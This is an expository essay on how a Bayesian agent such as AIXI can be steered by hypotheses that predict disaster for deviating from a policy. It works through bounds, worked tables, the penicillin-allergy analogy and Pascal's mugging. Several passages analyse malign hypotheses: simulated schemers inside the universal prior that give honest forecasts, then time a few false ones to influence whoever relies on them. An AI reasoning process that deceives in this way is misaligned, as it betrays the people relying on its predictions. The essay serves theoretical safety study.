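# How a hypothesis that predicts disaster for testing it can steer a Bayesian agent

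## Predicting, acting and the evidence an agent never sees

Some beliefs last because acting on them prevents anyone from testing them. A penicillin allergy on a medical record is a common example. A child gets a rash while taking antibiotics, a doctor records an allergy, and other doctors prescribe something else for years. *Beyond delabeling*, a study of children who had passed a test dose, points out that many of these rashes occur alongside a viral infection and don't indicate a lasting allergy. According to *Introduction of a penicillin allergy de-labelling program with direct oral challenge*, about one hospital inpatient in ten reports a penicillin allergy, and over 90% of those patients would tolerate the drug. The substitutes can work less well and have more side effects. But a patient can take them for decades without learning whether the allergy is real, because only taking penicillin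 could show that the record is wrong. When doctors do give it, they usually find out quickly. *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions aimed at delabeling* cites a 2021 review by Cooper and colleagues that pooled 13 studies of 1,202 low-risk patients, of whom 3.41% had mild reactions to a test dose, none had a serious reaction, and 96.5% could lose the label.

The same structure appears in the theory of Bayesian agents, which spread their belief over many hypotheses, update it as evidence arrives, and take the actions with the best expected results. One hypothesis may agree with the truth about everything that happens while the agent keeps to a certain course, but predict disaster if the agent ever leaves it. An agent that stays on course to avoid the disaster never collects evidence against the hypothesis. The allergy note was at least prompted by a rash, whereas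 a Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis some belief, often very little, before it has any evidence. Can a hypothesis with so little belief behind it control everything the agent does?

### Hypotheses, weights and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis here is a complete rule for forecasting: for any past, it gives a probability to each thing that could come next. The *prior weight* of a hypothesis is its share of the agent's belief before any evidence, and its *posterior weight* is its share after the agent has updated on the evidence so far. To make a forecast of its own, the agent averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, each counted according to its weight. This average is the *mixture*. If $w(\nu)$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ the probability that $\nu$ gives to an observation $e$, the mixture $\xi$ and Bayes' rule are

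$$\xi(e)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e), \qquad w(\nu\mid e)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one.

Suppose a patient carries the allergy label, and her doctor gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that she is allergic and 0.9 to the hypothesis that she isn't. Suppose also (these figures are invented) that an allergic patient has a 5% chance of having no reaction to a test dose, and a tolerant patient a 97% chance. The mixture then gives "no reaction" a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.878. If she takes the dose and has no reaction, the posterior weight of the allergy hypothesis is 0.005 / 0.878, or about 0.006, down from 0.1.

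A hypothesis that gave the observation probability zero is permanently ruled out. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero also stays there whatever the agent observes, so theorists usually give every hypothesis on the list some positive weight. They also tend to assume that the true hypothesis is on the list with positive weight, an assumption called *realizability*. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, calls this the only strong assumption in the set-up.

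### Rewards, horizons and value

An agent that acts must choose actions as well as predict what comes next. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Its history is the list of all its past actions, observations and rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history, and a *deviation* is any action that breaks the rule. Each hypothesis now describes an environment by assigning a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the action the agent has just taken.

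An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the theory makes later rewards count for less. The most common scheme, geometric discounting, multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. The *effective horizon* is roughly the number of future steps that still matter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines it as the smallest number of steps after which no more than a small chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight remains. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 459 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$. Under some other schemes the horizon grows as the agent ages. If the reward at step $t$ counts for $1/t^2$, the horizon is always about 99 times the agent's age, for the same $\varepsilon$.

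The *value* of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from following it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\nu$ the environment, $h$ the history up to step $t$, $r_k$ the reward at step $k$, $\gamma_k$ its discount weight and $\Gamma_t$ the sum of the discount weights from $t$ onwards. In the literature, *hell* means an environment or state that gives the lowest reward forever, and its value is 0. How bad hell is depends on the agent's horizon. For an agent that optimizes only the next reward, it is no worse than a single step with the lowest reward.

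An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in evaluates policies using a mixture of its hypotheses. A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' posterior probabilities. Because values lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with posterior weight 0.001 can lower the value of a deviation by at most 0.001, even if it predicts the worst possible outcome. But this limit depends on the posterior weight, which can be much larger than the prior weight the hypothesis started with, even if that prior weight was tiny.

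### The universal prior and AIXI

The *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is the standard proposal for an agent that knows nothing about its world in advance. Its list of hypotheses contains every environment that a computer program could generate. Each gets a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. A second construction feeds random bits to an idealised computer and measures how often a given output appears. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that, for prediction, the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Realizability is a much weaker assumption with a list this long. Leike argues that the current theories of physics are computable, so that the real world plausibly belongs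 on the list. However, no computer can run an agent that uses the universal prior, so a world that contains another such agent is missing from the agent's own list. The program lengths depend on the choice of programming language, or strictly of universal Turing machine (the idealised computer that runs the programs), but changing the machine alters them by at most a constant.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that takes this prior and maximises expected discounted reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. To choose an action, AIXI considers each available one, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, works out its best next action in every case, and so on into the future. It needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because this calculation already weighs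 the reward the mixture predicts from new knowledge against the risk of acquiring it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent does better on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, another agent may do far better. No computer can run AIXI, and Leike regards it as an abstract description of a very capable learner, not as a recipe for building one.

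### On-policy and off-policy

The consequences of the actions an agent takes are *on-policy*, and the consequences of the actions it doesn't take are *off-policy*. (Elsewhere in machine learning, these terms classify algorithms by whether they learn the value of the policy they are following or of a different one.) The distinction has no use for a system that engages only in *passive prediction*, forecasting a stream of data that arrives whatever it does. Every hypothesis makes a forecast about the same stream, so if two of them disagree about tomorrow, tomorrow's data will favour one of them. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Nobody can refute it until Wednesday, when anyone with an emerald can check. There is always another version with a later date, but each can be refuted once its date has passed. That is why a wrong hypothesis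 can cause a passive predictor only a limited number of errors.

An agent that acts gets a weaker guarantee. Given realizability, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. Leike notes that this does not make the policy a good one. A better policy may exist, but an agent that underrates it won't follow it and so won't discover the mistake. The agent sees no sign of a problem, because its forecasts about the policy it does follow keep coming true. Some researchers had conjectured that AIXI would nevertheless end up acting optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how the conjecture failed. One notable counterexample is a prior that strongly favours the hypothesis that any departure from an arbitrary policy will be punished forever.

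Bayes' rule shows why time does not help. Divide the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another and the mixture cancels:

$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h)}{w(\mu\mid h)}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\mu)}\cdot\frac{\nu(h)}{\mu(h)}.$$

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\nu$ be identical except that the agent gets reward 0 forever if it ever deviates from policy $\pi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the same probability to everything it observes. The last fraction is therefore 1 at every step, and the ratio of the weights doesn't change, even after a million steps. The same happens when the patient with the allergy label takes a substitute antibiotic. If both hypotheses give her a 98% chance of no reaction to it, then so does the mixture, and the weight of the allergy hypothesis after an uneventful course is 0.1 × 0.98 / 0.98 = 0.1.

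The ratio of the two weights stays fixed, but the weights can change a great deal. Suppose that the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits and that the added clause takes ten more. Both hypotheses start with almost no weight, about $2^{-1000}$ and $2^{-1010}$. As the evidence counts against other hypotheses, both weights rise in proportion, because the true hypothesis and its copy predict that evidence equally well. If every other hypothesis were ruled out, the copy would end up with about a thousandth of the agent's belief. That share depends only on the length of the clause, not on the complexity of the environment. Ten bits would be enough only for a very simple policy, and an elaborate one would need far more.

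The list also includes copies with the opposite clause, promises that predict the highest reward forever if the agent deviates. As long as the agent follows its policy, the evidence doesn't change their weight relative to the true hypothesis either. But if a promise has enough weight to sway the agent, the agent tries the deviation, and a single ordinary result refutes the promise. A threat with enough weight to sway the agent prevents that test. So threats can keep steering the agent after such promises have been refuted, even if both start with equal weight.

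### Forbidding and malign hypotheses

A *forbidding hypothesis* agrees with the others about what happens if the agent keeps to a certain policy, but predicts disaster if the agent departs from it. A *malign hypothesis* is one whose predictions come from a reasoning process that aims to influence whoever relies on them. These properties are easy to confuse, but a hypothesis can have either without the other, because the first concerns what it predicts and the second concerns where its predictions come from.

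The allergy label is a forbidding hypothesis, but nobody designed it to control anyone. A forbidding hypothesis in a universal prior doesn't need an author with a purpose either. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define one in a few lines of mathematics. It copies the ordinary predictions until the agent departs from a chosen policy, and predicts reward 0 from then on. A forbidding hypothesis may also be true, so an agent that obeys one is not always making an error. Some patients really are allergic to penicillin. Leike describes a robot that drives off a cliff and is too badly damaged to learn from it, and he observes that an agent has to avoid some mistakes without ever having seen an example.

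In the opposite case, a hypothesis is malign but forbids nothing. A tipster might give honest racing forecasts for a year so that his clients will trust a false one on the day it pays him. The clients need only watch the race to find him out. Some writers argue that the universal prior contains programs of this sort, in which simulated agents choose the output. Those agents could also produce a hypothesis that predicts disaster for testing it, if a threat served their ends better than a false forecast.

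Bayes' rule takes no account of motive, because it uses only prior weights and the probabilities of the evidence. If a purposeless program and a scheming one make identical predictions, the same observations multiply their weights by the same factor, and the agent has the same reasons to obey either. Motive matters to two earlier questions: how much prior weight programs containing a schemer have in total, and which policy such a schemer would choose to protect.

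## A predictor that only watches: a wrong hypothesis has a limited number of errors

For a system that only forecasts, the number of errors that wrong hypotheses can cause depends mainly on the prior weight $w$ of the true hypothesis. It doesn't depend on the length of the data stream.

### The total loss

The mixture's probability for a stream of observations is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and no term is negative. One of the terms belongs to the true hypothesis $\mu$, so the whole sum is at least as large as that term:

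$$\xi(x_{1:n})\;\ge\; w\,\mu(x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ observations. If $w$ is one in a million, the mixture gives the stream at least a millionth of the probability that the truth gives it. This holds after a billion observations just as it does after ten.

The next step turns the ratio into a score. The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. A forecast that gave the outcome probability 1 has a loss of 0, one that gave it a half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. A forecaster's probability for a whole stream is the product of its probabilities at each step. Logarithms turn products into sums, so its total log loss is minus the logarithm of its probability for the stream. Subtracting the truth's total from the mixture's gives

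$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n})+\ln\mu(x_{1:n})\;=\;\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\;\le\;\ln\frac1w .$$

With $w=2^{-20}$, which is about one in a million, the excess is at most 13.9, however long the stream.

This short proof appears in Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), where the inequality holds on every individual sequence, not just on average. The hypothesis in the role of $\mu$ does not have to be true. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. In *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (2001), Hutter obtained the same limit, $\ln(1/w)$, for the excess averaged over all the streams that the true hypothesis might generate.

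*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) restates the first bound of this kind, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. It concerns the squared difference, at each step, between the mixture's probability that the next bit is a 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of these squares stays below $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$. Under a universal prior, a source whose shortest program has $K$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the sum stays below about $0.35K$, or 347 for a program of 1,000 bits. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Solomonoff concluded that the errors must fall faster than $1/n$. This is right as a general trend, but a finite total still allows an isolated large error at any later step.

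### From loss to a count of errors

Many forecasts are definite guesses, which are either right or wrong. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that if a predictor that knows the truth has a finite expected number of wrong guesses, so does the mixture. A bound on squared error alone does not guarantee this. For example, if the informed predictor erred at step $n$ with a probability of about $1/n^2$ and the mixture with a probability of about $1/n$, the squared differences would have a finite sum, but the mixture's expected number of errors would be infinite.

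In the simplest case a few lines of argument give the exact limit. Suppose that every hypothesis names a definite next bit, without probabilities. The predictor takes a vote in which each hypothesis counts according to its weight, guesses the winning bit, and then discards every hypothesis that turned out wrong. Don't rescale the weights after a discard, so that the total starts at 1 and can only fall. Whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight chose the wrong bit, and all of them drop out. After $m$ wrong votes the remaining weight is therefore at most $2^{-m}$. But the true hypothesis never drops out, so the remaining weight is always at least $w$. It follows that

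$$2^{-m}\ge w,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad m\le\log_2\frac1w .$$

With $w=2^{-20}$, the vote can go wrong at most 20 times.

No method of prediction can guarantee fewer errors in every case. Suppose a list contains $2^{20}$ equally weighted hypotheses, one for each possible run of 20 bits, and all of them predict zeros from then on. Whatever the predictor guesses at each of the first 20 steps, one hypothesis on the list has the opposite bit every time. If that hypothesis is true, all 20 guesses are wrong.

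The low limit depends on the vote, however. Suppose another list has $2^{20}$ equally weighted hypotheses, where each false hypothesis errs on a single day and no two err on the same day. The vote never errs, because at most one hypothesis is wrong on any day. A predictor that instead picks one surviving hypothesis and follows it until it errs could, with bad luck, be wrong on more than a million days.

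If the source is noisy, even someone who knows the true probabilities will make errors, and the question is how many more the mixture makes. Hutter's 2001 theorem limits the expected excess to

$$H+\sqrt{4EH+H^2},\qquad H\le\ln\frac1w,$$

where $E$ is the expected number of errors of the informed predictor. With $w=2^{-20}$ and no noise, this gives 27.7, slightly looser than the 20 from the voting argument. If the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors, the mixture makes at most about 250 more, and if it makes a million, at most about 7,460 more, or 0.75%. So the excess can keep growing on a noisy stream, but it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the errors that nobody could have avoided.

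### A malign hypothesis that starts far ahead

These limits cover all wrong hypotheses together, including malign ones. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, the truth $\mu$ and a malign one $\nu$, and $\nu$ starts with 1,000 times the weight of $\mu$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of $\nu$ against $\mu$ after any stream $x_{1:n}$ are the starting odds multiplied by $\nu(x_{1:n})/\mu(x_{1:n})$. If $\nu$ gives the actual outcome a tenth of the probability that $\mu$ does whenever it makes a false forecast, say 0.09 against 0.9, the odds fall tenfold each time.

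| False forecast | Odds before it ($\nu$ : truth) | Mixture's probability for the actual outcome | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 : 1 | 0.091 | 2.29 |
| 2nd | 100 : 1 | 0.098 | 2.22 |
| 3rd | 10 : 1 | 0.164 | 1.70 |
| 4th | 1 : 1 | 0.495 | 0.60 |
| 5th | 1 : 10 | 0.826 | 0.09 |
| 6th | 1 : 100 | 0.892 | 0.01 |

After three false forecasts, $\nu$ and the truth have equal weight. The fourth forecast still tips the mixture very slightly towards the wrong outcome, and the fifth hardly affects it. The truth's prior weight is 1/1,001, so the total excess loss is at most $\ln 1001$, or 6.91. The last column already adds up to this limit, to two decimal places.

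The odds on $\nu$ sometimes rise by chance, which slows their fall. The truth gives the other outcome a probability of 0.1 and $\nu$ gives it 0.91, so on average one in ten such forecasts raises the odds by a factor of 9.1. The other nine each cut the odds tenfold, which far outweighs the one rise.

Waiting neither increases nor reduces the number of errors a malign hypothesis can make, so a reasoning process that wants influence can choose when to make them. Suppose it matches the truth's forecasts for a million steps. Each matching forecast multiplies the odds by 1, so at step 1,000,001 they are still 1,000 to 1, and three false forecasts still make them even. Going back to accurate forecasts after a false one doesn't help either, because the odds stay where the false forecast left them.

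### What the limit depends on

These results assume realizability, meaning that the truth has some prior weight. If it has none, $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the errors. Sterkenburg treats even the list of all computable sources as a restrictive assumption, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are." The list is truly universal only if a computer could generate every sequence we ever meet, a claim Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate.

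The problem is worse for predictors that a computer can actually run. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any such predictor, a program can compute its forecast at each step and write down a bit to which the forecast gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting stream is computable, but the predictor never does better than a coin toss on it. Its loss grows by at least 0.69 at every step, while the hypothesis that describes the stream exactly has no loss. The mixture over all computable sources escapes this argument only because no computer can run it. A practical predictor has to use a shorter list of hypotheses, and its guarantee covers only those.

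If the truth is not on the list of hypotheses, a malign hypothesis can gain by waiting. Suppose that the best honest hypothesis is only an approximation and gives each actual outcome 98%, while a malign one models the source better and gives each 99%. After 1,000 such steps, the odds have moved about 26,000-fold in favour of the malign hypothesis. If each false forecast cuts its odds by a factor of ten, it can make four more of them before losing that gain. Sterkenburg's inequality still holds for every hypothesis on the list, so the mixture's total loss can exceed the honest hypothesis's total by at most a fixed amount. But by relying on the better model, the mixture has built up a total well below the honest hypothesis's, so a late burst of false forecasts can add more loss before the total reaches that limit.

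The bound also depends on feedback, because the predictor can discount a hypothesis for a false forecast only after seeing what happened. Hutter's 2001 paper mentions delayed feedback as one way to extend the theory. If outcomes arrive a week late, a daily forecaster can repeat the same error for a week before any evidence counts against it. The bound does not limit errors on decisions whose outcomes never arrive.

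### Cost and timing

A limit of 20 errors is reassuring only if each error does little harm. Hutter discusses a bound on the losses of a forecaster who decides each day whether to take an umbrella or sunglasses. The bound grows in proportion to the gap between the smallest and the largest loss possible on one day. If someone who knew the truth would always have the smallest loss, the forecaster's excess loss is at most $2\ln(1/w)$ times that gap. With $w=2^{-20}$ this comes to about 28 of the worst possible days, which is bearable if the worst day means getting wet, but even one would be unacceptable for an engineer who forecasts whether a dam will hold.

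The limit also does not depend on when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagines asking a system algebra questions until its errors become very small, then switching to linguistics. The errors return. He explains that a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that knows only algebra, so the truth had a smaller prior weight than the algebra questions suggested. The theorem still holds, but the long run of good answers did not show that the errors were over.

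Readers argued over the same point in the comments under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a forum post about simulated agents in the universal prior. One defends a cut-down predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, because its total error has the usual kind of limit. Another replies that a hypothesis with goals of its own can predict very well on average, stay far below the limit, and choose when to make its few false predictions. The limit holds for the cut-down predictor, relative to the programs on its list, but it can't rule out a hypothesis that needs only one error at the right moment. The damage from that error depends on the decision based on it.

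### What carries over to an agent that acts

The umbrella forecaster acts, in a sense, but her choice doesn't affect whether it rains. Unlike most agents, including the patient with the penicillin label, she knows by evening how her choice turned out and how the other would have. Hutter explicitly assumes that choices don't affect the data, so the best policy is to minimise the expected loss of each step.

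Part of the guarantee survives when actions do affect the data. Fix the agent's policy $\pi$, and let $\nu^\pi(h)$ be the probability of the history $h$ if the agent follows $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The sum that defines the mixture has the same form as before, so

$$\xi^\pi(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu^\pi(h)\;\ge\; w\,\mu^\pi(h).$$

The policy contributes the same factors to both sides, and these cancel in the ratio. So when the agent follows a fixed policy, the bound of $\ln(1/w)$ holds for its forecasts of the observations and rewards that its actions bring about, just as it does for forecasts of a stream it only watches.

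An agent must predict more than the next observation, because the value of a policy depends on the whole discounted future. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that if the mixture gives positive probability to everything that can happen under the truth, then with probability one its forecasts of the entire future approach the true ones. Sterkenburg uses the same theorem to show that the mixture's forecasts converge. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two forecasts of the whole future that are nearly the same also give a policy nearly the same value. The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore converges to the true value.

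*Exploration Potential* (2016) calls this property *on-policy value convergence* and notes that the agent can have it even if its model of the environment never converges to the truth. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter cite Theorem 5.36 of Hutter's 2005 book, which also covers only the actions the agent takes.

A limit on lost reward would be more useful to an agent than a limit on wrong forecasts. In 2001 Hutter wrote that nobody had yet proved such a limit for an agent that influences its environment. Leike later explained that no general guarantee is possible because some environments contain traps from which an agent can't recover. An agent that falls into one can lose reward at every later step, compared with the best policy. An agent that doesn't explore may avoid the traps, but it keeps any bias in its prior.

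The malign hypothesis $\nu$ from the table could also steer an agent instead of a forecaster. It again starts 1,000 to 1 ahead of the truth, but now all its false forecasts are about deviations from $\pi$, and it agrees with the truth about everything that happens while the agent follows $\pi$. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* briefly mentions this option of making false predictions about choices that the agent is unlikely to make. The odds therefore stay at 1,000 to 1 as long as the agent follows $\pi$, even if the agent looks only one step ahead. Three false forecasts would still bring $\nu$ level with the truth, but the agent has to deviate before it can observe the first.

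## A choice between two options: how little weight is enough to prevent a test

If a hypothesis predicts disaster for testing it and has a thousand times the weight of the true hypothesis, almost no agent will run the test. Most such hypotheses have far less weight, and whether they can prevent a test depends on how much the agent expects to gain from testing.

### The threshold

Suppose an agent has two options. It can stay with its present policy, which has value $v$ under every hypothesis, or it can deviate. A forbidding hypothesis with posterior weight $m$ gives deviating the value 0. The rest of the agent's beliefs, averaged together, give deviating the value $u$. In the mixture, deviating is therefore worth $(1-m)u$, and the agent stays whenever

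$$v>(1-m)\,u,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m>\frac{u-v}{u}.$$

The fraction on the right is the improvement as a share of $u$. A forbidding hypothesis with 1% of the belief can block only improvements smaller than 1% of $u$. If the current policy is worth 0.5, such a hypothesis stops the agent from trying a deviation worth 0.505, but not one worth 0.51. Blocking a deviation worth 0.8 would take a weight of more than 0.375. A hypothesis needs nearly all the belief to hold the agent to a nearly worthless policy, and Leike and Hutter gave it that much in their theorem about AIXI.

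The effect is the same whether $m$ belongs to one hypothesis or is split among a thousand that all predict hell for the same deviation, because the mixture adds their weights. A less severe threat needs more weight to prevent the test. If the forbidding hypothesis gives deviating a value $d$ above 0, it needs a weight of $(u-v)/(u-d)$. With $v=0.5$, $u=0.505$ and $d=0.4$, that is nearly 5% instead of 1%. Severity also matters for the doctor who gives the penicillin allergy a weight of 0.1. She will keep prescribing a substitute that is 95% as good if she counts a reaction as the worst possible outcome, but she may well try the penicillin if she expects a rash that soon clears up.

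### A limit on influence

The argument extends to any number of options. Call the suspect hypothesis $\nu$, and let $\rho$ stand for all the agent's other beliefs, rescaled so that their weights add up to 1. The mixture is then $(1-m)\rho+m\nu$. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent chooses and $\pi'$ any alternative. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest value in the mixture,

$$(1-m)V^{\pi}_{\rho}+m\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}\;\ge\;(1-m)V^{\pi'}_{\rho}+m\,V^{\pi'}_{\nu}.$$

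Moving the terms for $\rho$ to one side and dividing by $1-m$ gives

$$V^{\pi'}_{\rho}-V^{\pi}_{\rho}\;\le\;\frac{m}{1-m}\big(V^{\pi}_{\nu}-V^{\pi'}_{\nu}\big)\;\le\;\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The last step uses only the fact that values lie between 0 and 1. So, judged by the agent's other beliefs, the policy it chooses is at most $m/(1-m)$ worse than the best one. For $m=0.01$ the limit is 0.0101. For $m=0.5$ it is 1, which excludes nothing because values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

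The derivation doesn't depend on what $\nu$ predicts, so the limit also holds for malign hypotheses, however well placed their threats are. But the limit applies to discounted value at a single moment, judged by the agent's other beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of these conditions leaves room for serious harm.

### A small loss at every step

Suppose the known option gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the other would give 0.505, but the agent doesn't try the other because it assigns 1% probability to a hypothesis that predicts disaster if it does. The probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses don't change while it stays with the known option, so a million steps later it does the same calculation and stays again. By then, at 0.005 per step, it has missed 5,000 units of reward, as much as the known option gives in 10,000 steps.

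In passive prediction, by contrast, if the truth had 99% of the weight and a false hypothesis had 1%, the false hypothesis could add at most $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01, to the total log loss over all time.

The agent never regards the loss as large. With a discount factor of 0.99, its whole future counts as much as 100 undiscounted steps. Whenever it looks ahead, it weighs a gain of 0.5 from switching, if the other option is safe, against a 1% risk of losing 50. It ignores what it has already missed. But for an owner who collects the rewards and values each of them equally, the loss grows in proportion to the agent's age.

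### When the case for testing is itself a long shot

So far, the agent's other hypotheses have agreed that deviating would be an improvement, but often they don't. Most may predict that an untried option is slightly worse than the familiar one, while a single unlikely hypothesis predicts a large gain. The hypothesis that predicts disaster then needs only enough weight to offset the expected gain from that one hypothesis.

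An agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and a known option that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the sums below use these totals, not values rescaled to between 0 and 1. The agent has three hypotheses about an unknown option: it gives 1 per step forever, it gives 0.49 and the agent can then go back, or it is a trap that leads to 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. The agent can tell from the first reward which hypothesis is true, so one test is enough.

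| The unknown option | Weight | Change in total reward from one test | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1 forever | 0.002 | +50 | +0.1 |
| pays 0.49 | 0.996 | −0.01 | −0.00996 |
| leads to 0 forever | 0.002 | −50 | −0.1 |
| Expected change | | | −0.00996 |

If the option is good, the agent keeps it and gains 0.5 a step, or 50 in total. If it is dull, the agent loses 0.01 and returns to the known option. If it is fatal, the agent loses 0.5 a step and can't return to the known option. The expected change is negative, so the agent takes the known option instead of testing. All three hypotheses predict the same 0.5 from the known option, so taking it doesn't change their weights, and the agent will never test.

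If the fatal hypothesis's weight goes to the dull one instead, the expected change becomes 0.1 − 0.998 × 0.01, or about +0.09, and the agent tests immediately. Moving 0.2% of the agent's belief from the dull hypothesis to the fatal one is therefore enough to stop it from ever testing. Any weight above about 0.18% on the fatal hypothesis would have the same effect.

If the unknown option is good, the agent's regret is 0.5 per step forever. A passive predictor with the same weights, forecasting the unknown option's reward, makes at most 8 errors, because $\log_2(1/0.002)$ is just under 9. Here it makes only one, because after predicting 0.49 and observing a reward of 1, it discards both false hypotheses.

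The example stays within the $m/(1-m)$ limit, which is about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 when $m=0.002$. Under the agent's other beliefs, the expected loss from refusing to test is about 0.0009. But those beliefs give the good hypothesis only 0.2% of their weight, and if it is true, the actual loss is 0.5, more than 500 times as large.

Whether the agent runs the test depends on the weight of the fatal hypothesis relative to that of the good one. Suppose the dull option gave a reward of exactly 0.5, so that the agent would lose no reward by testing if the dull hypothesis were true. Then a fatal hypothesis with two trillionths of the belief would prevent a test that a good hypothesis with one trillionth would otherwise justify. No fixed weight is enough to prevent a test in every case, because a fatal hypothesis needs roughly as much weight as the hypotheses that favour the test. A universal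 prior may not favour either side much, because a program for a lasting reward and a program for a lasting punishment can be about equally short.

A more patient agent has the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.999, the good hypothesis contributes +1 and the fatal one −1, and the sum is still −0.00996. Without the fatal hypothesis, the same patience would raise the expected gain from a test to about 0.99. Even without that hypothesis, impatience can prevent a test, since a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the expected gain to 0.00002. The economist Michael Rothschild found in the 1970s that a shop experimenting with prices can settle on the wrong one simply because experiments are costly.

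One could defend the agent on the grounds that, if good options and traps occur as often as its weights imply, agents that test will do slightly worse on average than agents that don't. Its calculation contains no mistake, so anyone who thinks it should test has to show that the fatal hypothesis deserves less weight.

### Threats without a ceiling

All these limits assume that values are bounded above and below. Suppose instead that they are unbounded, that obeying a threat means losing $c$, and that the threatened loss is $L$. The agent obeys whenever $mL>c$, so however small $m$ is, a large enough $L$ makes it obey. Passive forecasters also lose their protection, because a single error can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

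Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) gave the problem its name. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people. In this notation, one arrow means raising to a power, and each additional arrow repeats the operation before it. So $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is already a tower of exponents with that many threes.

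A universal prior gives this threat more weight than one might expect, because it penalises a hypothesis for the length of its program but not for the time or memory the program uses. A short program can compute the stranger's number. The magic powers need a longer description, which makes the whole story extremely improbable. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying the number of victims by that probability leaves the number practically unchanged.

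The stranger's claim is a forbidding hypothesis. It predicts an ordinary evening for those who pay and a catastrophe for those who refuse. Even refusing wouldn't test it, because the victims would die where the person who refused couldn't observe them.

The traditional answer to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God, is that there are many possible gods and their infinite rewards cancel out. Some readers of the post answered the stranger in the same way, arguing that he might kill the people even if he got the money, or only if he got it. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky had already noted in the post that finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If they don't, even a tiny difference is multiplied by the number of people the stranger threatens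 to kill, and the result determines what the agent does. Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory. He thought this would block the stranger's threat, but doubted that it was true, since it would favour a universe in which the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop. He left the problem open.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise and adds numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. He values each happy day equally, without limit, and doesn't discount the future. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal therefore expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, and he hands over the wallet.

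By the next evening Pascal will probably know that the promise was empty. If that makes him trust such offers less, another mugger can compensate by promising a larger reward. Someone who pays to avert a threat gets less evidence than Pascal does about whether it was real.

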